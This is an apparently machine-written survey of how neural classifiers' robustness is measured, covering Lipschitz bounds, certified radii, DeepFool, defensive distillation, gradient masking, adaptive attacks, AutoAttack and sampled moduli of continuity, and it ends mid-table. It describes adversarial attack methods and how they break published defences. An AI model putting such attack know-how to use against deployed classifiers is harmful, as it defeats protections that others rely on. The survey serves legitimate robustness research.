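# Measuring neural network robustness to adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs: distance ratios, Lipschitz bounds and certificates

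## Adversarial perturbations, distribution shift and the distances used to measure them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure fits to a set of examples. Its robustness is the degree to which its output stays the same when its input changes. Even a network with excellent test results can fail when someone slightly alters an input on purpose to change the network's answer, or when inputs start coming from a source unlike the training data, such as another camera or hospital. Since about 2013, researchers have developed a range of measures of how easily a network fails in these ways.

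### Scores, margins and the decision boundary

Most of these measures concern classifiers. A classifier takes in a list of d numbers. For a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the list has 784 entries, each between 0 and 1. The classifier returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. With two classes, the classifier can instead return a single score, whose sign decides the class and whose absolute value is the margin. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie or, when there is a single score, at which that score is zero.

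Real networks have far too many weights for anyone to find the boundary by inspection, so a toy network is useful for comparing methods. It has one input x, one score and three neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 3 ReLU(x − 2)

The first two neurons together output |x|, because one of them is always zero. The third outputs zero until x passes 2. The score is therefore 1 − |x| for every x up to 2, and 7 − 4x beyond that. It is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside, so the decision boundary consists of the two points −1 and 1. At x = 0.2 the score is 0.8. The nearer boundary point is 1, at a distance of 0.8, which is the true value that any method for measuring robustness there should approach.

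The slope of the score has size 1 up to x = 2 and size 4 after it. If no training data lie beyond 2, training did not constrain the slope there. Real classifiers also have such regions.

### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is the difference δ between an altered input and the original. Here δ has 784 entries, and its overall size can be measured in many ways. The two most common measures are the L2 norm, which is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and the L-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value among the entries.

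The L2 and L-infinity norms can rank the same two changes differently. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. The brightening is therefore 2.8 times as large as the single-pixel change in L2, but a tenth as large in L-infinity. A robustness figure means little without its norm, and neither norm matches very closely what a person would call a small change. The two norms are equal for the three-neuron network because it has only one input.

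### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a network's output. The practice predates deep learning, and Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, trace it to spam, where senders rewrite messages to get them past a filter. Early studies dealt with linear classifiers and others with similarly simple geometry. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017, extended the attack to neural networks and other non-linear classifiers. Their method follows the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, while staying within a fixed distance of the original input. They tested it on detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting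 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content tends to break the file. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest perturbation, measured in L2, that changes how the network classifies an image. The size of that perturbation is the minimum adversarial distance, which is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. (By the usual convention, a point exactly on the boundary counts as different.) Finding this distance exactly is hard in general, so they used an approximate search.

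For one small network trained on handwritten digits, the search found perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, or about 1.6 in L2) that reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of 0.3 per pixel, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5 percent of the images. With noise of 1.0 per pixel, a person could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

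Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, explained why random noise and adversarial perturbations differ so much in the size needed to change a classifier's answer. Near a flat stretch of boundary, only one direction leads straight across. A random direction in d dimensions has a component along it of only about 1/√d of its length, so random noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the answer. For 784 pixels, that factor is about 28. Their proof also covers curved boundaries if the curvature is small. They also treat an intermediate case, in which the attacker can search freely within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has 1 percent of the dimensions, the factor drops to 10, so even a little freedom to search removes most of the protection that randomness gives.

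### Worst case nearby, average case elsewhere

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it meets in use. Its effect shows up as an average, usually the share of correct answers in the new population. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two ideas side by side for corrupted images. Write P for the probability over images x with true class y. Robustness to corruptions such as snow or blur is then

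the average, over corruptions c, of P(the answer on c(x) is y),

with each corruption weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Nobody picks the corruption with the network in mind. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum over small perturbations. In the form that Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give for a perturbation size ε, it is

P(the answer on x is y, and no perturbation of size ε or less changes it).

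Under robust accuracy, an image counts as a failure if even one perturbation δ within the allowed size causes a misclassification, however unlikely that δ would be to turn up by chance.

A good result on one of these measures does not imply a good result on the other. The digit network above did well on average under moderate noise, but its worst-case accuracy was zero for much smaller perturbations. Conversely, a proof that no perturbation of L2 size 1 changes the answer on some digit would not cover the same digit brightened by a tenth, because that image is 2.8 away in L2 distance. With many shifts, there is no pair of inputs to compare. A photograph from a new hospital is not an altered copy of any training photograph, so there is no δ to measure, and one can only compare whole populations.

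### The distance ratio and the Lipschitz constant

To say how sensitive a network is, rather than only whether its answer flipped, one can compare how far its output moved with how far its input moved. For two inputs x and x′ the distance ratio is

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for whichever norm is in use. In the three-neuron network, the inputs 0.2 and 1 give a ratio of 0.8/0.8 = 1. The inputs 2 and 3 have scores −1 and −5, which gives a ratio of 4. The inputs 0.2 and −0.2 have equal scores and give 0.

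The Lipschitz constant L is the least upper bound on this ratio. The global constant covers all pairs of inputs, and a local constant covers only the pairs in a stated region, usually a ball around one input. For the three-neuron network, the global constant is 4, and the local constant within 1.8 of x = 0.2 is 1. Testing a finite number of pairs cannot prove an upper bound on the ratio, because an untested pair might have a larger ratio.

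The Lipschitz constant of a single smooth score is the largest norm its gradient reaches. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends this result to ReLU networks, whose gradients can jump where a ReLU switches on or off. The norm used for the gradient depends on how input distance is measured. For L2 distance, it is also the L2 norm. For L-infinity distance, it is the L1 norm, the sum of the entries' absolute values, because an attacker who can change every pixel by up to ε can push all of them in the harmful direction at once.

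People call a classifier Lipschitz when its scores have a finite Lipschitz constant. The answer itself has no finite constant if the classifier has more than one possible answer, because it jumps from one class to another at the boundary. The value of the scores' constant is usually unknown, but according to Brau and colleagues, every feed-forward network built from standard layers has a finite one, except networks that use attention, the mechanism at the core of language models.

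### The basic certificate

A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no perturbation below a stated size changes the answer. The stated size is the certified radius. With two classes and a Lipschitz constant in hand, the proof takes three lines. Suppose that x′ lies on the boundary or on the far side of it. The score then has to travel at least from f(x) to zero, so |f(x) − f(x′)| is at least |f(x)|. But by the definition of L, |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L‖x − x′‖. Hence

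‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x)| / L,

and no input closer than |f(x)|/L can have a different answer. Weng and colleagues picture this as a cone. From its value at x the score can fall no faster than a line of slope L, and the certified radius is the distance at which that line reaches zero.

The proof requires L to be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. Overestimating the constant only makes the radius smaller.

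For the three-neuron network at x = 0.2, the global constant gives a bound of 0.8/4 = 0.2, which is correct but only a quarter of the true distance. The bound is this loose only because the network is steep beyond x = 2, which is past the boundary and doesn't affect whether an input near 0.2 is safe. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that good classifiers in general should have this problem. An ideal classifier would be nearly flat within each class and change abruptly between classes, and those abrupt changes would determine the global constant used for every input.

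They fix this by using the local constant and capping the result. If the constant within a distance R of x is L(R), the certified radius is the smaller of |f(x)|/L(R) and R. The cap is needed because the local constant doesn't limit how f changes outside the ball. One can then choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. At x = 0.2, R = 1 gives a constant of 1 and a radius of 0.8, which is the exact distance. In experiments with kernel methods and networks with a single hidden layer, their local bounds on the constant were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

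With more than two classes, the certified radius in L2 is

margin / (√2 L),

where L is now the constant of the whole list of scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give a full proof, and the √2 is easy to account for. A perturbation δ moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖ in Euclidean length. The movement that does most damage lowers the winner and raises one rival by equal amounts. If each amount is a, then a² + a² = (L‖δ‖)², and the margin loses 2a, which is √2 L‖δ‖. The answer is safe as long as that loss is smaller than the margin. The general version in Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, replaces √2 by 2 when both inputs and scores use the L-infinity norm, since the winner can then fall by the full amount while the rival rises by the full amount. One can also avoid the factor altogether by bounding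 the constant of each difference between two scores directly, which is what Hein and Andriushchenko do.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness without a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times as large but doesn't change the network's answers or any input's distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues give an example in which ResNet-56, a standard 56-layer classifier, has a margin of 10.2 on a small colour photograph, yet the margin falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

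### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

Attacks and certificates approach the minimum adversarial distance from opposite sides. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.9 proves that the minimum is 0.9 or less. A certificate with radius 0.2 proves that it is at least 0.2. For any input, then,

certified radius ≤ minimum adversarial distance ≤ distance of the best attack so far.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap between the certified radius and the distance to the adversarial examples they found. In a small image classifier with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012 and the median adversarial distance was 0.97, about 80 times as large. They attribute most of the gap, a factor of about 40, to the difference between their computed upper bound on the Lipschitz constant and the true constant. This factor is approximate because they could only estimate the true constants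 from the largest gradients they found. After training designed to keep the constant small and the margins large, the median ratio of adversarial distance to certified radius fell to 1.72. A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, since the bound may just be loose.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust. In the PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stops almost immediately. When they added a term that steered the search towards harmless files, many more attacks succeeded. Researchers later called this problem gradient masking. The gradients are uninformative, so searches that rely on them miss adversarial examples that exist.

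A third kind of number comes from computing gradients at many random points near an input, taking or extrapolating the largest, and dividing the margin by it. CLEVER, the method of Weng and colleagues, works roughly this way, and Luo and colleagues note that it does not yield a formal certificate. In the three-neuron network, the score at x = 3 is −5 and the nearest boundary point is 1, so the true distance is 2. Sampling slopes only where there are training data would give a largest slope of 1 and a distance of 5, which is too large. The correct constant of 4 gives 1.25, a valid lower bound. A sampled estimate can still be useful for comparing networks, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound, since it may be above or below the true distance and one cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

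Biggio and colleagues point out that training barely constrains the score in regions where inputs almost never occur. An attacker can still choose inputs from those regions, and a proof that covers all inputs must account for them.

### A stable answer may be wrong

All of these distances describe whether an answer changes, without reference to the true class. If the correct class at x = 0.2 were the negative one, the three-neuron network would be wrong there, and the certificate would prove that it stays wrong for every input within the certified radius. Brau and colleagues state this limit explicitly and add that certifying correctness would require some access to the truth at the time of use, and that no current method comes close to having such access.

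To avoid rewarding stability alone, evaluations usually also check the network's answers against the true classes of a test set. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least that radius. A network that gives the same answer to every input has an unlimited certified radius everywhere, but on a test set with ten equally common classes its certified accuracy is only 10 percent at every radius. Certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy at the same radius on the same inputs, and it may be lower because some inputs may be robust without being provably so.

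## DeepFool: the nearest adversarial example a search can find

One way to estimate the minimum adversarial distance is to search for an adversarial example as close as possible to the input and measure its distance. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced one of the simplest searches that does this well. The search approximates the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest point where the approximation's predicted class changes, and repeats from there.

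### How the search works

Suppose first that there is one score and that it really is linear, f(x) = w·x + b. The boundary is then flat, the shortest way to it runs along w, and the distance is |f(x)|/‖w‖ in L2. The perturbation that reaches it is −f(x) w/‖w‖². A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool puts the gradient at the current point in place of w:

next x = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

If the predicted class has not changed, the algorithm computes the gradient at the new point and steps again. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps. Because the steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, the algorithm lengthens the total by 2 percent at the end.

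With several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival class by dividing the predicted class's lead over that rival by the norm of the lead's gradient. It then steps towards the rival with the smallest estimated distance, which may not be the runner-up. For example, a rival that trails by 2 with a gradient of norm 4 has an estimated distance of 0.5, so it isTreated as closer than a rival that trails by 1 with a gradient of norm 1, whose estimated distance is 1.

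On the three-neuron network, the score at x = 0.2 is 0.8 and the slope is −1, so a single step of 0.8 reaches the boundary at 1.0. Without the extra 2 percent, this is the exact distance. Starting from x = 3 takes two steps. The score there is −5 and the slope is −4, so the first step moves 1.25 to the left, to x = 1.75. The score there is −0.75 and the slope is −1, so the second step covers the remaining 0.75.

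The search doesn't always end at the nearest boundary point. Many attacks start from a random point near the input, and one that started at −0.1 would follow the falling score left to −1 and give a distance of 1.2. This is a valid upper bound, because the adversarial example is real, but it is 50 percent larger than the true distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that DeepFool is greedy and may not find the smallest perturbation.

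### Relative perturbation size

To summarise a whole network, the DeepFool paper divides each perturbation's norm by the norm of the image and averages over the test set:

average of ‖r(x)‖ / ‖x‖,

where r(x) is the perturbation found for image x. The table gives the paper's L2 figures for three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). The last column is for the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step.

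| Network and data | Test error | DeepFool | Search of Szegedy and colleagues | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

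These networks are long obsolete, but the comparison between attacks is still useful. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than the older search and usually needed fewer than three steps. For LeNet on MNIST, it took about a tenth of a second per image, while the older search took more than four seconds. The fast gradient sign figures are much larger, partly because they use one step size for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90 percent of them. They also rank the two ImageNet networks in the opposite order from DeepFool.

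A weak attack can also give a misleading picture of how training affects robustness. The DeepFool paper reports an experiment in which a Network in Network classifier was trained further on fast gradient sign examples and its robustness was tracked with both attacks. Measured with DeepFool, robustness fell after the first extra pass through the data. The fast gradient sign measurements did not show this fall and overstated the later improvement.

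Dividing by the image's norm causes a separate problem, because that norm depends on which input counts as zero. For the three-neuron network at x = 0.2, the relative size is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If we add 10 to every input and have the network subtract it first, every answer and every distance stays the same, but the relative size drops to 0.8/10.2, or about 0.078. Image software makes this kind of shift whenever it subtracts the average colour from a picture. Relative sizes are therefore comparable only between networks with the same preprocessing. Even then, comparing them across data sets is doubtful, since a digit on a black background has a small norm. Reporting the undivided distance, and stating which norm measures it, avoids the problem.

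### Why random noise misses the nearest example

A cheaper test would be to add random noise and see whether the answer changes. For a linear score, a short calculation shows where the factor of √d between random and adversarial perturbations comes from. Let v be a random direction of length 1 and θ the angle between v and w. Moving a distance t along v changes the score by t‖w‖ cos θ, so reaching the boundary takes

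|t| = (minimum adversarial distance) / |cos θ|.

The squared cosines between w and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. By symmetry, the squared cosine for a random direction averages 1/d, so cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size and t is about √d times the minimum distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, so √d is about 388.

Drawing more noise samples does not help much. If the noise is ten times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, it changes the answer only when cos θ is at least 0.1, about 39 times the typical size of cos θ in that many dimensions. No feasible number of random draws would include such a direction. A network can therefore pass any practical noise test at that length and still have an adversarial example at a tenth of the distance.

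Real networks follow the linear prediction closely. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation within random subspaces of m dimensions, where the linear prediction is that it grows by a factor of √(d/m). On four image classifiers, with subspaces as small as 1 percent of the full dimension, the average factor they measured was within 10 percent of the prediction. Their search was similar to DeepFool, so the distances they compared are upper bounds on the true smallest distances. They also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these words too faint to see changed a classifier's answer to "pineapple".

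*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise. Randomized smoothing uses noise quite differently, adding it to a classifier's inputs to build a certificate.

### A defence that only stopped the search

In 2015, a defence called defensive distillation seemed to make adversarial examples almost impossible to find. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut an attack's success rate on one network from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent, and that it shrank the gradients attacks use by a factor of 10³⁰.

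The method modifies the softmax, the final step that turns scores z into probabilities proportional to e^z. It first trains a network with every score divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. It then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. After training, the second network runs with T set back to 1.

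*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains why this stopped the attacks. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. In the paper's measurements, the average L1 norm of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. When the division is removed after training, the softmax gives a probability so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. DeepFool, applied to the probabilities, then has no direction to step in.

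The three-neuron network shows the same effect. Multiplying its score by 100 and converting the result to a probability gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−100 f(x))). At x = 0.2, p differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, so the computed slope is zero and the search stops where it started, even though the boundary is still at x = 1. If DeepFool uses the score instead, the factor of 100 cancels and it steps 80/100 = 0.8, as before.

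Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack also works on the scores. For a chosen wrong class, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c × (amount by which the wrong class still trails),

where the second term is zero once the wrong class wins. If c is too small the search never reaches the wrong class, and if c is too large it goes further than necessary, so the attack tries 20 values of c with up to 10,000 gradient steps each. On distilled networks it succeeded on every image they tried. Distillation had raised the average distance to the closest adversarial example from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10. Doubling a distance is some improvement, but it is nothing like what a success rate of 0.5 percent had suggested. On MNIST, the temperature had almost no correlation with the distance (−0.05).

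The same experiments showed that, on ordinary networks, DeepFool can find adversarial examples much farther away than the nearest one. On CIFAR-10, its average distance was 0.85, five times that of the new attack. On ImageNet, its average was 0.91, compared with 0.32 for the new attack. However, the new attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier ones.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

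Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. All nine were presented as able to withstand attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

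The attack handled each kind of masking differently. If a defence cleaned up the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, the attack ran the operation as normal but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. Against defences that altered the image at random, the attack averaged gradients over many random draws. Where a long internal computation made the gradients vanish or explode, the attack searched over a different set of variables that avoided the computation.

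Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that something is wrong with an evaluation:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- Unlimited perturbations still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
- Allowing larger perturbations doesn't raise the success rate.

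Passing all these checks does not rule out gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Researchers still began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues criticised this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022). Masking also affects estimates that involve no attack, such as CLEVER, because they sample the same gradients.

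The alternative is an adaptive attack, which is designed for one particular defence after studying how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation by its own authors. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen of these defences and reduced the accuracy of each substantially below what had been claimed. Its attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Often the defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had maximised a quantity that can be highest at an input the network still classifies correctly, so even a perfect search could have failed. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

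### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test is still useful for comparing networks, even if it can't replace an expert. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. AutoAttack checks whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance, rather than looking for the minimum distance, and so estimates robust accuracy at that given distance. The estimate is an upper bound, since a fifth attack might succeed where the four did not.

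Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases a loss and then moves the image back inside the allowed distance. Croce and Hein's version starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, going back to the best point so far. One of the two uses a loss that they designed to be immune to the scaling behind defensive distillation:

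−(score of the true class − best other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. The third attack, FAB, looks for small perturbations, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. In 13 cases, it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

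RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. Its best-known ranking is for CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 3 percent of the brightness range per pixel. The maintainers accept that adaptive attacks are sometimes necessary, and they lower a model's score when someone finds a better attack. But they argue that AutoAttack is mostly accurate if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it allows.

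Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74 percent on that test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), three points above the previous best. The best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images is close to 100 percent. They used adversarial training, or training on attacked images, with 300 million synthetic pictures. There has been little sign of rapid progress since. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 models for this test from RobustBench, and none was newer than 2024. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool that checks for masked gradients before scoring a model, still described a network with 70.69 percent as the state of the art.

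Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks of different sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality and fitted a formula for the loss. For data of perfect quality it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. The authors convert that remaining loss into a robust accuracy of about 90 percent. Getting there would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of 2024. Their own best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extrapolates a very long way and assumes that training methods stay the same.

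People may not do better than 90 percent either. In a small study, participants looked at attacked images that had fooled the best network, and the authors estimated that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original label. An attacked horse, for example, might no longer look like a horse. If that estimate is right, a perfect score would require a network to give answers people consider wrong, and part of the remaining gap comes from the test.

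### Can the margin replace the distance?

A strong attack can take thousands of gradient steps per image, whereas the margin can be computed directly from the model's output. The margin could replace the distance for identifying fragile inputs if a larger margin always meant a larger minimum adversarial distance. Researchers call this property margin consistency. It holds exactly for a single linear score, where the distance is the margin divided by the constant ‖w‖.

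It can fail when there are several classes, even if all the scores are linear, because the nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the runner-up. It also doesn't support comparisons between networks. Distillation, for example, multiplied the scores by about 80 but at most roughly doubled the distances.

The three-neuron network is margin-consistent over only part of its input range. For every x up to 2, the margin equals the distance. But the margin is 5 and the distance 2 at x = 3, while both are 3 at x = −4, so ranking by margin puts these two inputs in the wrong order. A real network can be tested by running a strong attack on a sample of inputs and comparing their ranking by margin with their ranking by estimated distance, but the result depends on the sample. If all the test inputs here lay between −2 and 2, the rankings would agree and the test would miss the failure at 3.

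## The discrete modulus of continuity: ratios of output distance to input distance

Attacks search around one input at a time. One can also compare unmodified inputs from a data set in pairs and record how far apart the network's outputs are. This requires no gradients or knowledge of the architecture. Dölz, Multerer and Palma (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, summarise such comparisons in a curve they call the discrete modulus of continuity.

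### From pairs of inputs to a curve

For a set of sampled inputs and a distance t, the discrete modulus of continuity is

ω(t) = the largest ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ among sampled pairs with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ t.

The discrete modulus of continuity never decreases as t grows, because a larger t can only add pairs. It is zero for any t below the distance between the two closest samples. The ordinary modulus of continuity is defined the same way but covers every pair of points in a region, sampled or not.

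The largest distance ratio among the sampled pairs equals the largest value of ω(t)/t. If a pair's inputs are r apart and its outputs are s apart, then ω(r) is at least s, so ω(r)/r is at least the pair's ratio, s/r. Conversely, any nonzero value ω(t) is the output distance of some pair whose inputs are a distance r ≤ t apart, and that pair's ratio, ω(t)/r, is at least ω(t)/t. The largest ratio is also the slope of the lowest straight line through the origin that stays on or above the graph of ω.

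In the three-neuron network, the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1.5 have scores 1, 0.5 and −0.5, so all three pairs have a ratio of 1. Adding x = 3, which lies beyond the training data and has a score of −5, raises the largest ratio to 3, because the scores at x = 1.5 and x = 3 differ by 4.5 and the inputs are 1.5 apart. This ratio is below the true Lipschitz constant of 4 because the slope still has magnitude 1 between 1.5 and 2. Only a pair with both points at 2 or beyond would give a ratio of 4.

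The full modulus of continuity contains more information than the Lipschitz constant alone. Dölz and colleagues give the example of tanh(x) between −100 and 100. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, which would allow the outputs of two inputs 200 apart to differ by 200, but they never differ by more than 2. The square root between 0 and 1 has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its slope grows without limit near zero, but it does have a modulus of continuity, √t.

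### Computing the curve, and how fast it converges

The exact algorithm compares every pair of samples and keeps the largest output distance for each t on a grid. N samples form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or about 1.2 trillion for the 1.55 million ImageNet photographs in the paper. A minibatch version shuffles the data, splits it into batches of C inputs and compares only inputs in the same batch, so the number of comparisons grows with N × C instead of N². Its result is never larger than the exact one because it takes the maximum over fewer pairs. For a small network trained on MNIST, Dölz and colleagues found a largest ratio of 0.179 with batches of ten and 0.242 when they compared all 70,000 images with each other.

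They also prove a bound on how far the sampled curve can fall below the true one. If every point in the region lies within r/2 of a sample, then at any t ≥ r the gap is at most three times the largest change the function can make over a distance r. As samples become denser, r shrinks and the gap goes to zero.

A second theorem concerns the largest value of ω(t) divided by a chosen increasing function of t. Its error bound also depends on the distance between the two closest samples, because dividing by a tiny distance magnifies any error. The paper illustrates the theorem with a power of t low enough for the bound to shrink. For the Lipschitz constant, where the divisor is t, the bound is uninformative. The error cannot exceed the constant, but the bound is always at least roughly four times the constant, because samples that cover the region this densely always include two that are no more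 than r apart. The largest sampled ratio still converges to the Lipschitz constant as the samples fill the region, but the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

Both theorems need samples throughout the region, which is infeasible for images. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, a grid with only two brightness levels per pixel would need 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, samples. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) uses samples more efficiently by concentrating them where earlier ones suggest large ratios, but its result is still only the largest ratio among the sampled pairs.

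### Trained, overfitting and underfitting networks

Dölz and colleagues first tested the method where the Lipschitz constant is known. For a network with a single linear layer, it is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. In a network of this kind trained to predict California house prices, the constant was 1.12 and the largest sampled ratio was 1.11. This is an easy case because a linear map's ratio depends only on the direction from one input to the other.

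For deeper networks, they used a reference curve, computed by replacing the network's outputs with the correct answers. A network that has learned the task should have a similar curve. On the housing data, three-layer networks that fitted well followed the reference closely at larger distances. Five-layer networks explained at least 92 percent of the variance in the training prices but almost none in the test prices, and their curves overshot the reference. Twenty-layer networks failed to learn even the training data. Their outputs were almost constant, with a largest ratio of around 10⁻⁷.

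The single largest ratio would have been misleading here. It was between 1.75 and 1.95 for the overfitting networks and between 5.17 and 5.60 for the ones that fitted well, so the overfitting networks would have looked more stable. To compare whole curves, the paper computes

1 − (total gap between the two curves) / (total height of the data's curve),

which is 1 for identical curves, about 0 for a network with constant output and negative for one that overshoots badly. The well-fitting networks scored 0.69 to 0.74. The published housing scores for the other two groups appear to be swapped, since the overfitting networks have scores of almost exactly zero and the nearly constant ones have negative scores.

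In classification, each label is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, so two labels are √2 apart if their classes differ. The data's curve is therefore zero up to the smallest distance t′ between two examples of different classes, and √2 from there on. Any function that reproduces the labels exactly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least √2/t′. On MNIST, the well-fitting networks scored about 0.95 after training, compared with about 0.01 before.

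The largest experiment used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the minibatch algorithm. Training raised the curve considerably. The largest ratio in the trained network was 0.0077 with batches of 10 and 0.0106 with batches of 100 or 1,000. The agreement between batches of 100 and 1,000 is only weak evidence of convergence, because even batches of 1,000 include only about one in 1,550 possible pairs.

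A more basic reason not to read these ratios as a measure of adversarial robustness is that two different photographs are almost never as close together as a photograph and its adversarial version. DeepFool changed the predictions of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, with perturbations of about 0.27 percent of the image's norm. A data set of ordinary photographs has practically no pairs that close together. Adding the attacked images to the sample would supply some such pairs.

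### An upper bound below an observed ratio

Any observed ratio is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it can expose an incorrect upper bound. Dölz and colleagues compared their ratios with the output of *ECLipsE* (2024), a method that bounds the constant by working through the weights layer by layer. The figures for the three- and five-layer housing networks were:

| Layers, neurons per layer | ECLipsE | Largest sampled ratio |
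|---|---|---|
| 3, 50 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3, 100 | 4.41 | 5.17 |
| 3, 200 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5, 50 | 2.05 | 1.81 |
| 5, 100 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| 5, 200 | 1.80 | 1.95 |

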